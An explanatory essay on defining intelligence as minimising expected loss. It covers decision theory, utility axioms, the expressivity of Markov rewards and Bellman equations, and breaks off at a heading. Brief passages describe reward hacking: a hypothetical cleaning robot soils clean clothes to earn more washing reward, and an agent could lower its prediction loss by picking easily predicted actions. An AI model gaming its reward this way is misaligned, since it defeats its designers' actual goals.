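# Defining intelligence as minimising expected loss

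## What does it mean to say that intelligence minimises expected loss?

Intelligence has no agreed definition. Psychologists have tied it to test scores and biological adaptation, and computer scientists have tied it to reward and the pursuit of goals. According to Joseph Chen's *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter examined more than 70 definitions before proposing their own in 2007. Some proposals treat intelligence as a kind of optimisation, in which an intelligent system forecasts what will happen and acts so that as little as possible goes wrong on average. A compact version defines intelligence as a predictive process that minimises expected loss under constraints.

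That wording has no standard source, but similar definitions have been published. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), which approaches the subject from thermodynamics, defines intelligence as a "resource-bounded capacity" of an adaptive system to acquire, compress and use internal structure that improves its prediction, control and robustness across a range of environments. A large random table does not qualify, however many states it contains, because its contents do not help the system to act. The expected-loss definition is easier to test because it specifies a quantity and the direction in which it should change.

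### Process, prediction, loss and constraints

The loss has the most exact meaning of the four parts. A loss function gives each outcome a number, and a higher number is worse. For example, a wasted trip might count as 1 and a successful one as 0. That number has to capture everything the agent cares about, and whether it can do so for every goal is an open question. Expected loss is an average over a set of situations, each with its own weight. Someone has to choose those situations, and the choice matters because an agent that does well in a kitchen may do badly in a forest.

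A system reduces its loss by predicting, but prediction may not be enough for intelligence. Chen points out that weather-forecasting systems predict well, yet most people do not consider them intelligent. Two research traditions also give prediction different roles. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, the agent uses prediction to increase a reward that is defined separately. Active inference, a theory that grew out of neuroscience, represents even an agent's wants as a probability distribution over what it will observe. It is not obvious whether the two traditions minimise the same quantity.

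Calling intelligence a process is a claim about how a system achieves low loss. Suppose one system works out its answers and another looks them up in a stored table. If both answer correctly, their losses are equal. Anyone who would call only the first system intelligent therefore has to rely on the word "process" to distinguish them. They also need a way to distinguish general intelligence from skill, which is good performance on a given task, however the system acquired it.

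Real agents have finite time, memory, energy and data, so they cannot weigh every possibility as an ideal agent would. These limits can change which behaviour is best, since spending an hour on computation may cause a greater loss than the mistake it prevents. A Cambridge thesis, *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, starts from classical expected utility theory and aims to develop a mathematical framework for adaptive systems with limited resources.

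If "minimises" is taken literally, only agents with the lowest possible expected loss are intelligent, and no human achieves that on every task. To be usable, the definition has to be comparative, so that of two agents under the same constraints, the one with the lower expected loss is more intelligent.

### Two doors and a sign

For example, an agent faces two doors, and food is equally likely to be behind either one. Opening the door with food gives a loss of 0, and opening the other gives a loss of 1. The agent can read a sign that shows which door has the food, but reading it adds a loss of 0.1.

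Those costs make up the loss function. A policy is a rule that says what the agent does after each possible history of observations. If the agent may read the sign at most once and must then open one door, it has six policies that involve no chance. It can open the left door at once or the right door at once. The other four begin with the sign, because each of the two possible messages could send the agent to either door. (Only one of these four follows the sign whatever it says. The rest ignore it or contradict it, which is foolish but still a policy.)

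The expected loss of a policy is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. For opening a door at once, this is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Each attempt results in a loss of either 0 or 1. An agent that opens the left door and happens to find food has a loss of 0 on that attempt, but its policy still has an expected loss of 0.5. Expected loss is therefore a property of a policy together with a set of probabilities, and a single result is weak evidence of it.

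Economists usually work with utility, where a higher number is better, and reinforcement learning works with reward, but the problem is the same. *Decision Theory* (2003), a set of lecture notes from MIT, turns any loss function into a utility function by putting a minus sign in front of it. This also reverses the sign of the average, so the policy with the lowest expected loss has the highest expected utility. Opening a door at once has an expected loss of 0.5 and therefore an expected utility of −0.5, and any policy with a lower expected loss has a higher expected utility by the same amount.

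Loss and utility have different zero points. The MIT notes describe a loss as a measure of how far off a decision was, relative to the other decisions available. Utility is measured on a more absolute scale, on which some states of the world can be better than others whatever the agent does. In each state, the notes' relative loss is the utility of the best decision minus the utility of the decision the agent made.

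Suppose instead that the meal is equally likely to be behind either door, but is worth 3 if it is behind the left door and 2 if it is behind the right, and that a wrong choice brings nothing. Opening left then has an expected utility of 1.5, and opening right has 1.0. An agent that opens left misses the meal worth 2 half of the time, for an expected relative loss of 1.0, while one that opens right misses the meal worth 3 half of the time, for a loss of 1.5. Opening left is better by both measures. For each door, expected utility and expected loss add up to 2.5, which is the average value of the best decision and which the agent cannot influence. The justification for assuming that an agent's preferences fit a utility function comes from the axioms behind utility.

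### Wald's statistical decision theory

Statisticians had this framework long before anyone proposed it as a definition of intelligence. A textbook chapter, *Decision functions*, traces the idea to an 1887 remark by Edgeworth about Gauss and Laplace. Edgeworth was describing expected loss when he wrote that, in measuring a physical quantity, they looked less for the value most likely to be right than for the value most advantageous to assign, given both how often and how seriously the method errs.

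The mathematician Abraham Wald generalised the idea. The University of St Andrews' online biography, *Abraham Wald*, dates the main step to a 1939 paper. Wald treated the two central problems of statistics at the time, testing hypotheses and estimating quantities, as special cases of a single decision problem. He defined loss functions for this problem, and risk functions, which give the expected loss of a decision rule.

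Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) contains the mature theory and uses the inspection of a manufactured lot as a running example. An inspector has to accept or reject the lot without knowing what share of it is defective. Checking every unit would cost too much, so the inspector draws a sample. The loss from accepting is zero if the defective share is at or below some threshold, and above the threshold it grows in proportion to the excess. The loss from rejecting a good lot is defined in the same way. Wald also allowed a cruder loss, which he called simple, of 0 for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one.

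Wald asked the inspector to choose a whole rule, called a "decision function". After any set of observations, the rule specifies whether to stop and decide or to keep observing, and if so, what to observe. Such a rule is now called a policy. Its risk is the expected loss from the final decision plus the expected cost of the observations. The two doors are a very small problem of this type. The 0 and 1 for the doors form a simple loss function, and the 0.1 for the sign is a cost of observation.

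Wald's theory leaves two gaps that any definition of intelligence built on it will inherit. The first is that the theory can rank policies given a loss function but does not supply one. Wald assumed that the statistician has the loss function before the analysis starts. He conceded that numerical losses may be hard to set when the decision is whether to accept or reject a scientific hypothesis, and in such cases he instead classified decisions as correct or wrong.

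The other gap is that risk depends on the true state of the world, which the agent does not know. Wald counted one rule as uniformly better than another only if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. For an agent that opens a door without reading the sign, that standard settles nothing:

| Policy | Loss if food is left | Loss if food is right | Average with equal probabilities |
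|---|---|---|---|
| Open left | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Open right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Toss a fair coin and open that door | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No row is uniformly better than any other. A Bayesian gives each state a prior probability and compares the policies' average losses, which here are all equal. A minimax decision maker compares worst cases instead and prefers the coin, whose worst-case loss is 0.5, compared with 1 for the other two. The proposed definition uses "expected loss" in the Bayesian sense, so it is incomplete without the prior probabilities.

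### When the decision is itself a forecast

So far the agent has chosen a door, but it could also state how likely it thinks the food is to be behind each one. The usual loss is then log loss, also called surprise, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. If the agent gives each door a probability of 0.5, its surprise is about 0.693 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) wherever the food is.

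Entropy is the average surprise of a forecaster who knows the exact distribution of outcomes. For the two doors it is 0.693 nats, and no forecaster can do better on average without further information. If a second forecaster wrongly gives the left door a probability of 0.75 and the right door 0.25, the surprise is 0.288 nats when the food is on the left and 1.386 when it is on the right. Each happens half of the time, so the average is 0.837. This is the cross-entropy, the average surprise when outcomes follow one distribution and the forecast follows another. The difference between the cross-entropy and the entropy, here 0.144 nats, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how far the forecast is from the truth and is zero only when they agree.

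*ANTE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents to forecast the checkable results of their actions, splits the agents' prediction loss into divergence and entropy in this way. Training can remove the divergence but not the entropy, which depends on the environment and on the spread of actions the agent takes. An agent could therefore lower its loss either by learning to predict its environment better or by choosing actions whose results are easier to predict.

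A wrong forecast also distorts what the agent expects from its own decisions. The second forecaster believes that opening the left door has an expected loss of 0.25, when the true figure is 0.5. *ANTE* gives a limit on this gap, the square root of twice the divergence, which holds when payoffs are no larger than 1 and the forecast follows mechanically from what the agent has seen. Here the limit is about 0.54, and the actual gap is 0.25.

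But the bad forecaster does no worse when choosing a door. Opening the left door on a false hunch has an expected loss of 0.5, the same as the well-calibrated forecaster gets by opening either door. A better log loss does not always mean a better result in the task, so anyone who uses "expected loss" in a definition has to say which loss they mean.

### Three claims about intelligence and loss

People who connect intelligence with expected loss make different claims. Some mean that intelligence *is* low expected loss or, with the sign changed, high expected performance. The best-known example is *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which extracts the common features of well-known informal definitions and turns them into a mathematical measure for arbitrary machines. It defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, regardless of what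 goes on inside the agent. If Anyone Builds It's *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, offers the word "engine" as a comparison. An engine is anything that turns non-mechanical energy into motion, though rocket engines, electric motors and hamster muscles have very little in common inside.

Chen imagines a person inside a robot of superhuman strength, speed and precision. Together they solve more problems than the person could alone, although the same mind is in control. Chen uses this example against definitions of intelligence as problem-solving, but it applies equally to defining intelligence as minimising expected loss, because the robot lowers the loss without adding intelligence. A defender can reply that the body belongs among the constraints, so only agents with equal bodies should be compared. I think that reply works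 for the robot, but it requires "under constraints" to cover much more than limits on time and memory.

Others mean a causal claim, that intelligence is whatever *produces* low expected loss. Chen leans towards a similar view of successful adaptation, which he calls more the result of intelligence than its definition. Migrating birds, for example, adapt well partly by instinct. The two claims give different results at the doors if the food is always on the left. A device that can only turn left then has an expected loss of 0, and so does an animal that has learned from experience where the food is. The identity claim implies that they are equally intelligent in that building. Under the causal claim, one can examine what produces the low loss, for instance by moving the food and seeing which of them changes course.

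Another claim is that training a system to minimise a loss produces intelligence. This is an empirical hypothesis about learning, and it could be true even if intelligence is something other than low loss, much as exercise produces fitness without being fitness. David Silver and colleagues defended a version of it in 2021, in terms of reward. In their example, a squirrel that hides nuts needs motor control, memory, perception and some social sense, all of which can serve the single aim of limiting its hunger. Chen discusses their proposal as a definition, which obscures this distinction, because the squirrel is better evidence about where abilities come from than about what the word "intelligence" means.

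Chen notes that researchers have already built systems specifically to solve IQ-test problems. A low loss on an IQ test shows that such a system was trained successfully, but not that it can do anything else.

The formulation tested here refers to a "process that minimises", which makes it closest to the causal claim. But its mathematics comes from the identity claim, and much of its recent plausibility comes from the success of training. Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for the others.

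### Carnap's four tests of a definition

People use the word "intelligence" loosely, so Chen judges definitions of it by a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced a similar problem with "probability" and described the method in *Logical Foundations of Probability*. Carnap called the task explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that science can use. Because the everyday concept is vague, he thought it made no good sense to ask whether the replacement is right or wrong. One can ask only whether it is satisfactory, and whether it is more so than its rivals. Chen reports that the AI researcher Pei Wang had already applied Carnap's criteria to definitions of intelligence in 2019.

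Carnap set four tests for a new concept that is meant to replace an old one. One is that it should be similar enough to ordinary use to replace the old concept in most cases. The similarity need not be close. Zoologists, for example, benefited when they stopped counting whales as fish. But a definition of intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres, which is Chen's example, fails this test however precise it is.

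To be exact, a concept must have rules of use clear enough to connect it with the rest of science, as molecular motion does for temperature. Chen adds that, for comparisons between people and machines, the terms must mean the same for both. "Memory" fails this test because one can install more of it in a computer but not in a person. The expected-loss definition is mathematically exact once the loss, the probabilities and the constraints are specified. Until then, it is a template for many definitions, which may differ on who is intelligent.

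A concept is fruitful if it helps scientists formulate general laws. Carnap ranked concepts that measure things above those that compare them, and those that compare above those that classify, but he warned that being quantitative does not make a concept fruitful. Some psychologists had defined quantities by exact test procedures, then abandoned those quantities when they found no laws connecting the results with anything else. Because researchers can tell only in hindsight whether a concept was fruitful, Chen looks for two signs in advance: whether researchers can test the definition with reasonable resources, and whether the test results carry over to similar situations in the world. Simplicity comes last, and Carnap used it mainly to choose between concepts that do about equally well on the other criteria.

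Chen requires that a definition not be seriously deficient on any of the four criteria. Of the six definitions he examines, two bear directly on expected loss: prediction and reward maximisation. He rates prediction well on fruitfulness and simplicity but finds it falls short on similarity to ordinary use, so he proposes a definition that adds the ability to benefit from one's predictions. Reward maximisation is also simple, but he faults it on similarity and fruitfulness.

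His main complaint about similarity starts from the marshmallow experiment, in which children could have more sweets if they waited. He argues that scoring reward at every moment favours the greedy child, while scoring only the final result cannot separate foresight from luck. Neither problem is serious for expected loss. A loss that accumulates over the whole episode counts the sweets a greedy child gives up, and averaging over many episodes evens out luck. However, estimating that average requires many trials or a good model of the situation.

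The complaint about fruitfulness is harder to answer. Chen imagines a puzzle game as a test for people and machines. A machine is built to maximise the score, but a person may give up some points to enjoy the game, and so finish lower while doing well by their own standards. Scoring each player by their own internal reward would be fairer, but nobody knows how to measure that reward in people or compare it with a machine's. The same problem arises if we use loss, which is reward with the sign reversed.

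## Can every goal be written as a loss function?

Wald assumed that the decision maker already had a loss function. Whether every agent with goals must have one is a question about preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in their 1947 work on game theory, with four axioms for choosing between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities.

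Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries, even if it finds them equally good. Transitivity means that if the agent likes soup at least as much as bread, and bread at least as much as salad, it also likes soup at least as much as salad, which rules out cycles of preference. Independence means that if the agent prefers soup to salad, it should also prefer a coin flip that gives soup on heads and bread on tails to a flip of the same coin that gives salad on heads and bread on tails, because the two differ only in what heads gives. Continuity means that if bread ranks between soup and salad, there is some chance of soup, with salad otherwise, that the agent finds exactly as good as getting bread for certain.

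By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if the agent ranks all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. (*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a version of the proof that a computer can check.) The break-even points determine the utilities. If soup has a utility of 1 and salad has a utility of 0, and the agent is indifferent between bread and a 70% chance of soup with salad otherwise, then bread has a utility of 0.7. Subtracting each utility from 1 gives a loss of 0 for soup, 0.3 for bread and 1 for salad.

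The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Utilities of 15 for soup, 12 for bread and 5 for salad would lead to the same choices, since bread is still 70% of the way from salad to soup. As Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) explain in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, multiplying the whole function by a positive number and adding a constant are the only changes that preserve the agent's preferences. Different agents' scales therefore have no common zero or unit. If two agents with different goals have expected losses of 0.3 and 0.5, nobody can tell from those figures which one is doing better.

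Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in their work on human judgement that people often violate the axioms. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) reply in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that expressing a goal is different from behaving well in pursuit of it. For example, a dieter who eats cake may still have a consistent goal.

### The reward hypothesis

A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility applies to a whole outcome, which for an agent that acts over time can be its entire history of observations and actions. Reinforcement learning instead gives the agent a reward, a single number, at each step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004, as his reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of these rewards. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts the hypothesis among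 the dogmas that shape the field.

The AI pioneer John McCarthy described intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Bowling and colleagues point out that if both he and Sutton are right, solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building AI. (The "reward is enough" proposal of Silver and colleagues is a related but separate claim.)

If rewards may depend on everything that has happened so far, the hypothesis follows almost directly from the four axioms. The reward at each step is the increase in the utility of the agent's history. Suppose a three-day trip has a utility of 3 after the first day, 7 after the second and 10 after the third. The daily rewards are 3, 4 and 3, which add up to 10. But computing such rewards generally requires a complete memory of the past. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends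 only on the current state of the environment and the agent's current action. Some goals cannot be expressed as a Markov reward.

### Two gates and two lamps

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagined a designer, Alice, who has to convey a task to a learner, Bob, through rewards. Alice can specify the task by listing the policies she would accept. The rewards succeed if every policy on her list earns the highest possible expected return and every other policy earns less. Return is the total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. The researchers proved that for some environments and some lists, no Markov reward succeeds.

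For example, suppose a robot alternates between a north gate and a south gate, and lights either a red or a green lamp at each. Alice wants the same colour at both gates and does not mind which. The robot's choice of lamp does not affect where it goes next, so the reward it collects at one gate does not depend on which lamp it lights at the other. Let N-red be the total reward it collects at the north gate if it always lights red there, and define N-green, S-red and S-green in the same way.

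| Policy | Acceptable to Alice? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Red at both gates | Yes | N-red + S-red |
| Green at both gates | Yes | N-green + S-green |
| Red north, green south | No | N-red + S-green |
| Green north, red south | No | N-green + S-red |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to N-red + N-green + S-red + S-green, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. If each acceptable policy earned more than each unacceptable one, the acceptable pair would have the larger sum. The sums are equal, so no choice of rewards can rank the policies this way, whatever the discount. Abel and colleagues used a version in which the agent has to take a different action in each state. Swapping the names of the colours at one gate turns that version into this one.

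Alice could reward red at both gates, or green at both gates. But she cannot write a Markov reward that allows either colour as long as it is the same at both gates. The same difficulty arises when an agent on a grid must choose one direction and keep moving in it, but the state records only its position.

Abel and colleagues also tested random lists of acceptable policies, 200 for each data point, in small environments that usually had four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, no reward function matched some of the lists. The share of lists that a reward function could match fell as the policies on a list became less alike, though the researchers warn that such trends may depend on the environments they used. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists.

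Alice can still express her goal by giving the robot a reward of 1 each time its lamp matches the one it lit at the previous gate. This reward depends on the past, but it becomes Markov again if the state includes the last colour. Bowling and colleagues cite later work by Abel's group that handles the original example by constructing a new state. The 2021 result therefore limits what rewards can express under a given description of the state, and some of the goals it rules out become expressible when the description is richer.

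### What Markov rewards require

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. In their framework, an agent's preferences are over histories and don't depend on any particular environment. One policy counts as at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the history it has produced so far is always at least as good as the other's. They also let the discount vary from step to step, so the same formula covers tasks that end, discounted future rewards and long-run average rewards.

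The four axioms are not enough for this, so there is a fifth, temporal indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same step, such as ten minutes in a queue, before two possible futures may reduce how much the agent cares about the difference between them, but only by a factor, γ, that lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every pair of futures. For example, a good meal might have a utility of 10 and a poor meal a utility of 2. If γ is 0.5 and the queue brings a reward of −1, then queueing for the good meal is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4 and queueing for the poor one is worth −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0, so the gap shrinks from 8 to 4.

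Bowling and colleagues could not use utilities in an axiom about preferences, so they expressed this one through lotteries. One lottery gives a 2/3 chance of the queue and then the good meal, and a 1/3 chance of the poor meal at once. The other gives a 2/3 chance of the queue and then the poor meal, and a 1/3 chance of the good meal at once. The axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between them, and in the example both are worth 10/3. In general, the probabilities are 1/(1 + γ) and γ/(1 + γ). When γ is 1, they are equal, and the agent does not mind which of two equally likely futures the queue delays, even if it much prefers one of them.

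Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward and discount γ make the utility of a history equal to the reward for its first step plus γ times the utility of the rest. If the empty history has a utility of 0, only the unit of the reward is arbitrary.

Alice's wish about the lamps breaks the fifth axiom. After a green lamp in the north, she prefers green in the south. The axiom rules this out if she prefers red at the south gate considered by itself, because multiplying a gap by γ never reverses it. It also rules this out if she has no preference about the south gate by itself, because multiplying a gap of 0 by γ leaves it at 0.

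In another counterexample from Abel and colleagues, Alice insists on a certain action in a state that the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude this one for a different reason. Two policies that differ only in such a state produce the same histories, so neither can be better than the other in their framework.

It also matters whose observations make up the history. A parent goes on caring about a child who is out of sight, so a reward based only on what the parent observes would miss part of the goal. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to cases where a designer sends the agent its rewards. The designer has preferences over their own observations, which may include things the agent cannot see.

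### Goals that break the axioms

Some goals cannot satisfy the axioms, no matter how much information the state includes. Shakerinava and colleagues consider an agent for which one outcome, such as a fatal accident, is so bad that no benefit justifies any additional chance of it. This agent has no break-even point, so it violates continuity, and no single loss function can reproduce its preferences. If an accident has a loss of 1,000,000, the agent will accept a one in two million risk of it to avoid a certain loss of 1. A larger finite loss lowers the risk the agent will accept, but never to zero. An infinite loss also fails, because a 1% chance and a 50% chance of an accident would have the same expected loss.

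In 1954, Hausner showed that without continuity, utilities become lists of numbers. The agent compares these lists as a dictionary orders words, looking at a later entry only when the earlier ones are tied. Such preferences are called lexicographic. Shakerinava and colleagues extend the theorem to decisions over time and show that with one unsafe outcome, two numbers are enough. The agent first maximises its chance of staying safe and then, among equally safe policies, its expected reward. In their example, some moves carry a 0.1 probability of disaster. The agent gives up a high reward where a safer route exists, but takes the reward where both routes are equally dangerous.

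An agent that follows the lexicographic rule will give up any amount of reward for the smallest gain in safety, which few people would do. In an environment with finitely many policies, assigning a large enough loss to accidents gives the same best policy as this rule. But how large the loss must be depends on the environment, and no finite value works for all of them. This is a problem for a definition of general intelligence, which has to cover many environments.

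Limits on risk can conflict with independence. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue that biological drives often act as limits that an animal must respect, whereas reinforcement learning would treat them as quantities to maximise. Suppose an animal must keep its risk of death to 10% or less. A meadow offers 10 units of food at a 20% risk, and a thicket offers 4 units at no risk, so the animal must prefer the thicket.

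Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the animal goes out or stays at home with no food and no risk. Going to the meadow on heads gives an average of 5 units at a 10% risk, which is within the limit. Going to the thicket on heads gives an average of only 2 units. The animal now prefers the meadow, although the two plans differ only in where it goes on heads.

The animal's best plan is to toss a coin between the meadow and the thicket, which brings 7 units of food on average at a 10% risk. To imitate this with a single loss, we could subtract 0.3 units of food for each percentage point of risk. The meadow, the thicket and the coin toss would then all score 4, so always going to the meadow would be as good as tossing the coin, despite carrying twice the allowed risk. With any larger or smaller penalty, the animal should always go to the same place. The animal violates independence because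 the limit applies to the average risk of the whole plan. It would satisfy independence if death were simply a very large loss.

A dislike of variation can violate more than one axiom. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives a payment of 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second payment of 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it chooses the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They trace the problem to a violation of temporal indifference and solve it by recording the first payment in the state. But if the agent scores each lottery by its average minus three times its variance, it also violates independence, and adding information to the state does not fix that. It prefers a certain 2 to a certain 0, but it prefers a certain 0 to a fair coin that pays 2 or 0, because the coin has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, which gives a score of −2.

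One can choose how widely to apply the independence axiom. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies it only to randomness in the environment, which allows an agent to value randomness in its own actions.

Hamidi and Deacon also argue that completeness fails in biology because species in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, have no common ranking. This is weaker evidence, because the axiom concerns one agent's preferences and their example concerns the products of evolution. Bowling and colleagues mention a better candidate for a counterexample, the virtues of justice and mercy. A person may be unable to rank these two virtues and still not think them equally good.

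One response is to keep several rewards separate. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) studies this option for goals defined by lists of acceptable and unacceptable policies. Several rewards together can express goals that a single reward can't, but Bowling and colleagues note that this added expressivity comes from violating at least one axiom.

### Rewards as a language for goals

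Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare rewards to a language. A reward function is the syntax of a goal, and a preference over policies is its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions that rank policies in the same way have the same meaning. The results about Markov rewards are then results about how much one language can express. (Their informal version of the 2021 theorem says that every finite environment has a task that no Markov reward can express. That is too strong, because with one state and two actions, a reward can favour either action or treat them equally.)

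Abel and Ho list other languages that can express more than Markov rewards, including lexicographic goals, constraints and temporal logic, which describes the order in which events should happen. But Markov rewards allow efficient planning by dynamic programming, which breaks a long decision problem into single steps. They may therefore be popular more because they make computation easier than because of any fact about goals.

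Translating a goal into rewards can also accidentally change the goal. Abel and Ho imagine a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, for motivation, aims each day to beat the previous day's time. Unless she is also averse to slower days, her best policy is to slow down and speed up again indefinitely.

If some goals can't be written as loss functions, then defining intelligence as minimising expected loss excludes agents with those goals. For example, an animal whose goal includes a strict limit on average risk would not count as intelligent, however well it kept to the limit, unless we redescribed its goal.

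### Does everything minimise some loss?

The opposite worry is that a loss function is too easy to find. For any behaviour, we can write down a loss that adds 1 for every departure from it. The behaviour then has an expected loss of 0, the lowest possible, so everything is intelligent if intelligence only means minimising some expected loss. For example, a rock minimises a loss that adds 1 whenever it moves, and a chess player who loses every game minimises a loss that adds 1 for any move except the ones she made.

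This is consistent with the example of the lamps, because Alice can always reward a single policy by penalising the robot for any other lamp. She runs into difficulty when she wants to express a preference among several policies, and one observed behaviour reveals little about such a preference. Bowling and colleagues make the related objection that, if a goal is defined through behaviour, achieving it involves little more computation than carrying out the policy that defines it.

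Adding "under constraints" makes the problem worse. If a rock's inability to move counts as a constraint, then staying still is its only policy, so the rock minimises every loss function.

Suppose the loss can depend only on outcomes, not on actions. In the original two-door example, let the agent read the sign without penalty, and let the only outcomes be "food" and "no food", with different losses. An agent that ignores the sign and always opens the left door has an expected loss halfway between the two, so some other policy does better. An agent that reads the sign and then opens the wrong door is optimal only if it wants to avoid food, in which case it is avoiding food competently. This restriction therefore excludes some behaviour, but what it excludes depends on how we describe outcomes. If "the left door is open" also counts as an outcome, always opening the left door can be optimal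 again. Similarly, if the rock's position counts as an outcome, staying still can be optimal for the rock.

Requiring the loss to be simple works better for the chess player. A loss built to fit her play has to list her moves, so it is about as long as a record of her games. "Checkmate the opponent" is short and accounts for many of a strong player's moves. But "stay still", which describes a rock, is also short. To exclude the rock, we would have to require the loss to be much shorter than a direct description of the behaviour, since for a rock the two are equally short. This comparison also depends on the language we use for the descriptions.

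Sutton's answer draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. According to Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, notes on a 2016 essay, Sutton thinks that whether a system has a goal depends on how an observer relates to it. Someone who lives in a house can best understand the thermostat as trying to keep the house at a set temperature, while a technician repairing it should think about its mechanism. In a 2020 paper, summarised in mkschleg's *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, Sutton describes a goal-achieving system as one that we can understand more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms.

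This excludes the rock, because supposing that it wants to stay still does not help predict what it will do. If someone moves it, it stays in the new place. If a squirrel's route to its nuts is blocked, it will look for another, and an observer who knows that it wants the nuts can predict this without knowing anything about its nervous system.

The drawback is that goals then depend on the observer. An engineer who could calculate a squirrel's every movement from its cells would not need goals to explain what it does. For that engineer, the squirrel would have no goals and therefore, by McCarthy's definition, no intelligence. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) accepts the similar conclusion that whether a system is an agent depends on arbitrary choices, such as where to draw the boundary between the system and its environment.

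*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) takes the opposing view that behaviour alone cannot settle whether something is an agent. A brain keeps its capacity for agency even if the body cannot carry out its intentions, while a thermostat only reacts and has no internal process for evaluating alternatives. On that view we have to look inside the system, but Sutton's test can still be useful if we specify the observer, for example as someone with limited time and no access to the mechanism. Such an observer can predict a squirrel's behaviour much better by assuming it has goals, but gains nothing by assuming that a rock does.

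The emptiness objection is strongest when someone chooses the loss afterwards to fit what the system did. An examiner can avoid much of this problem by choosing the loss before seeing the behaviour, as Wald's statistician did. If the task is to find food, for example, a rock does badly. But when nobody set an animal's goals, we often have to infer the loss from its behaviour, and then we need a test like Sutton's to tell whether the inferred goal explains anything.

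## How does reinforcement learning use expected loss?

Even when someone has chosen the loss in advance, the agent still has to find behaviour that keeps it low. This is difficult if an action that brings a small loss now leads to a large one later, or if the agent cannot observe the facts it needs. Reinforcement learning has exact methods for both difficulties, but they are practical only for small problems.

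### Return and the Bellman equation

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.5 per year, next year's reward counts half as much as this year's, and the following year's counts a quarter as much. Losses can be discounted and summed in the same way.

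Suppose a roof is either sound or leaking. Each year, the owner of a leaking roof can put a bucket under the leak, for a loss of 2, or repair the roof, for a loss of 2.5. A bucket leaves the roof leaking, while a repaired roof is sound the next year. A sound roof brings no loss, but there is a 50% chance that it will leak a year later. Let the discount be 0.5. (This makes the owner very impatient, but it keeps the arithmetic short.)

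A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Here it gives expected total losses, so lower is better. L is the total from a leaking roof and S is the total from a sound one. If the owner always uses the bucket, L is this year's loss of 2 plus half of the same total, so L = 2 + 0.5 × L, which gives L = 4. If the owner always repairs, L = 2.5 + 0.5 × S and S = 0.5 × (0.5 × S + 0.5 × L), which give L = 3 and S = 1. Always repairing lowers the expected total loss from a leaking roof from 4 to 3, although this year's loss is 2.5 instead of 2.

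Each of these equations splits a long future into one step and the value of whatever state comes next. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, applies the same split to the best policy. If J(s) is the lowest expected total loss that any policy can achieve from state s, then

J(s) = the minimum over actions a of [loss(s, a) + discount × the expected J of the next state].

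For the leaking roof, the bucket gives 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 and the repair gives 2.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3. The minimum, 3, equals the value of always repairing, so that policy is optimal.

### Are such agents greedy?

With a value function, an examiner can score a single decision by its immediate loss plus the average loss that follows from it. By this measure, the bucket is 0.5 worse than the repair when the choice is made, even if the repaired roof happens to leak again a year later. Chen's complaint about greedy agents is fair if the examiner scores each year separately, because that would favour the bucket.

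The answer is only partial, because the best choice also depends on the discount. Suppose a child can have one sweet now or two in ten minutes. With a discount of 0.95 per minute, the two later sweets are worth about 1.20 sweets now, so the child should wait. With a discount of 0.9, they are worth about 0.70, so the child should eat the one sweet now. An impatient child who does so makes no mistake by their own standard, and the examiner can call that child less intelligent only by imposing a different discount.

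Looking further ahead can make behaviour worse. Chen imagines a robot that is rewarded for cleaning dirty clothes, so it soils clean ones to wash them again. A robot that considered only the reward for its next action would have no reason to soil a shirt, since soiling earns nothing in itself. The fault is in the reward, but maximising cumulative return makes it more serious because the robot also counts the reward for the later wash.

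### Reading the sign

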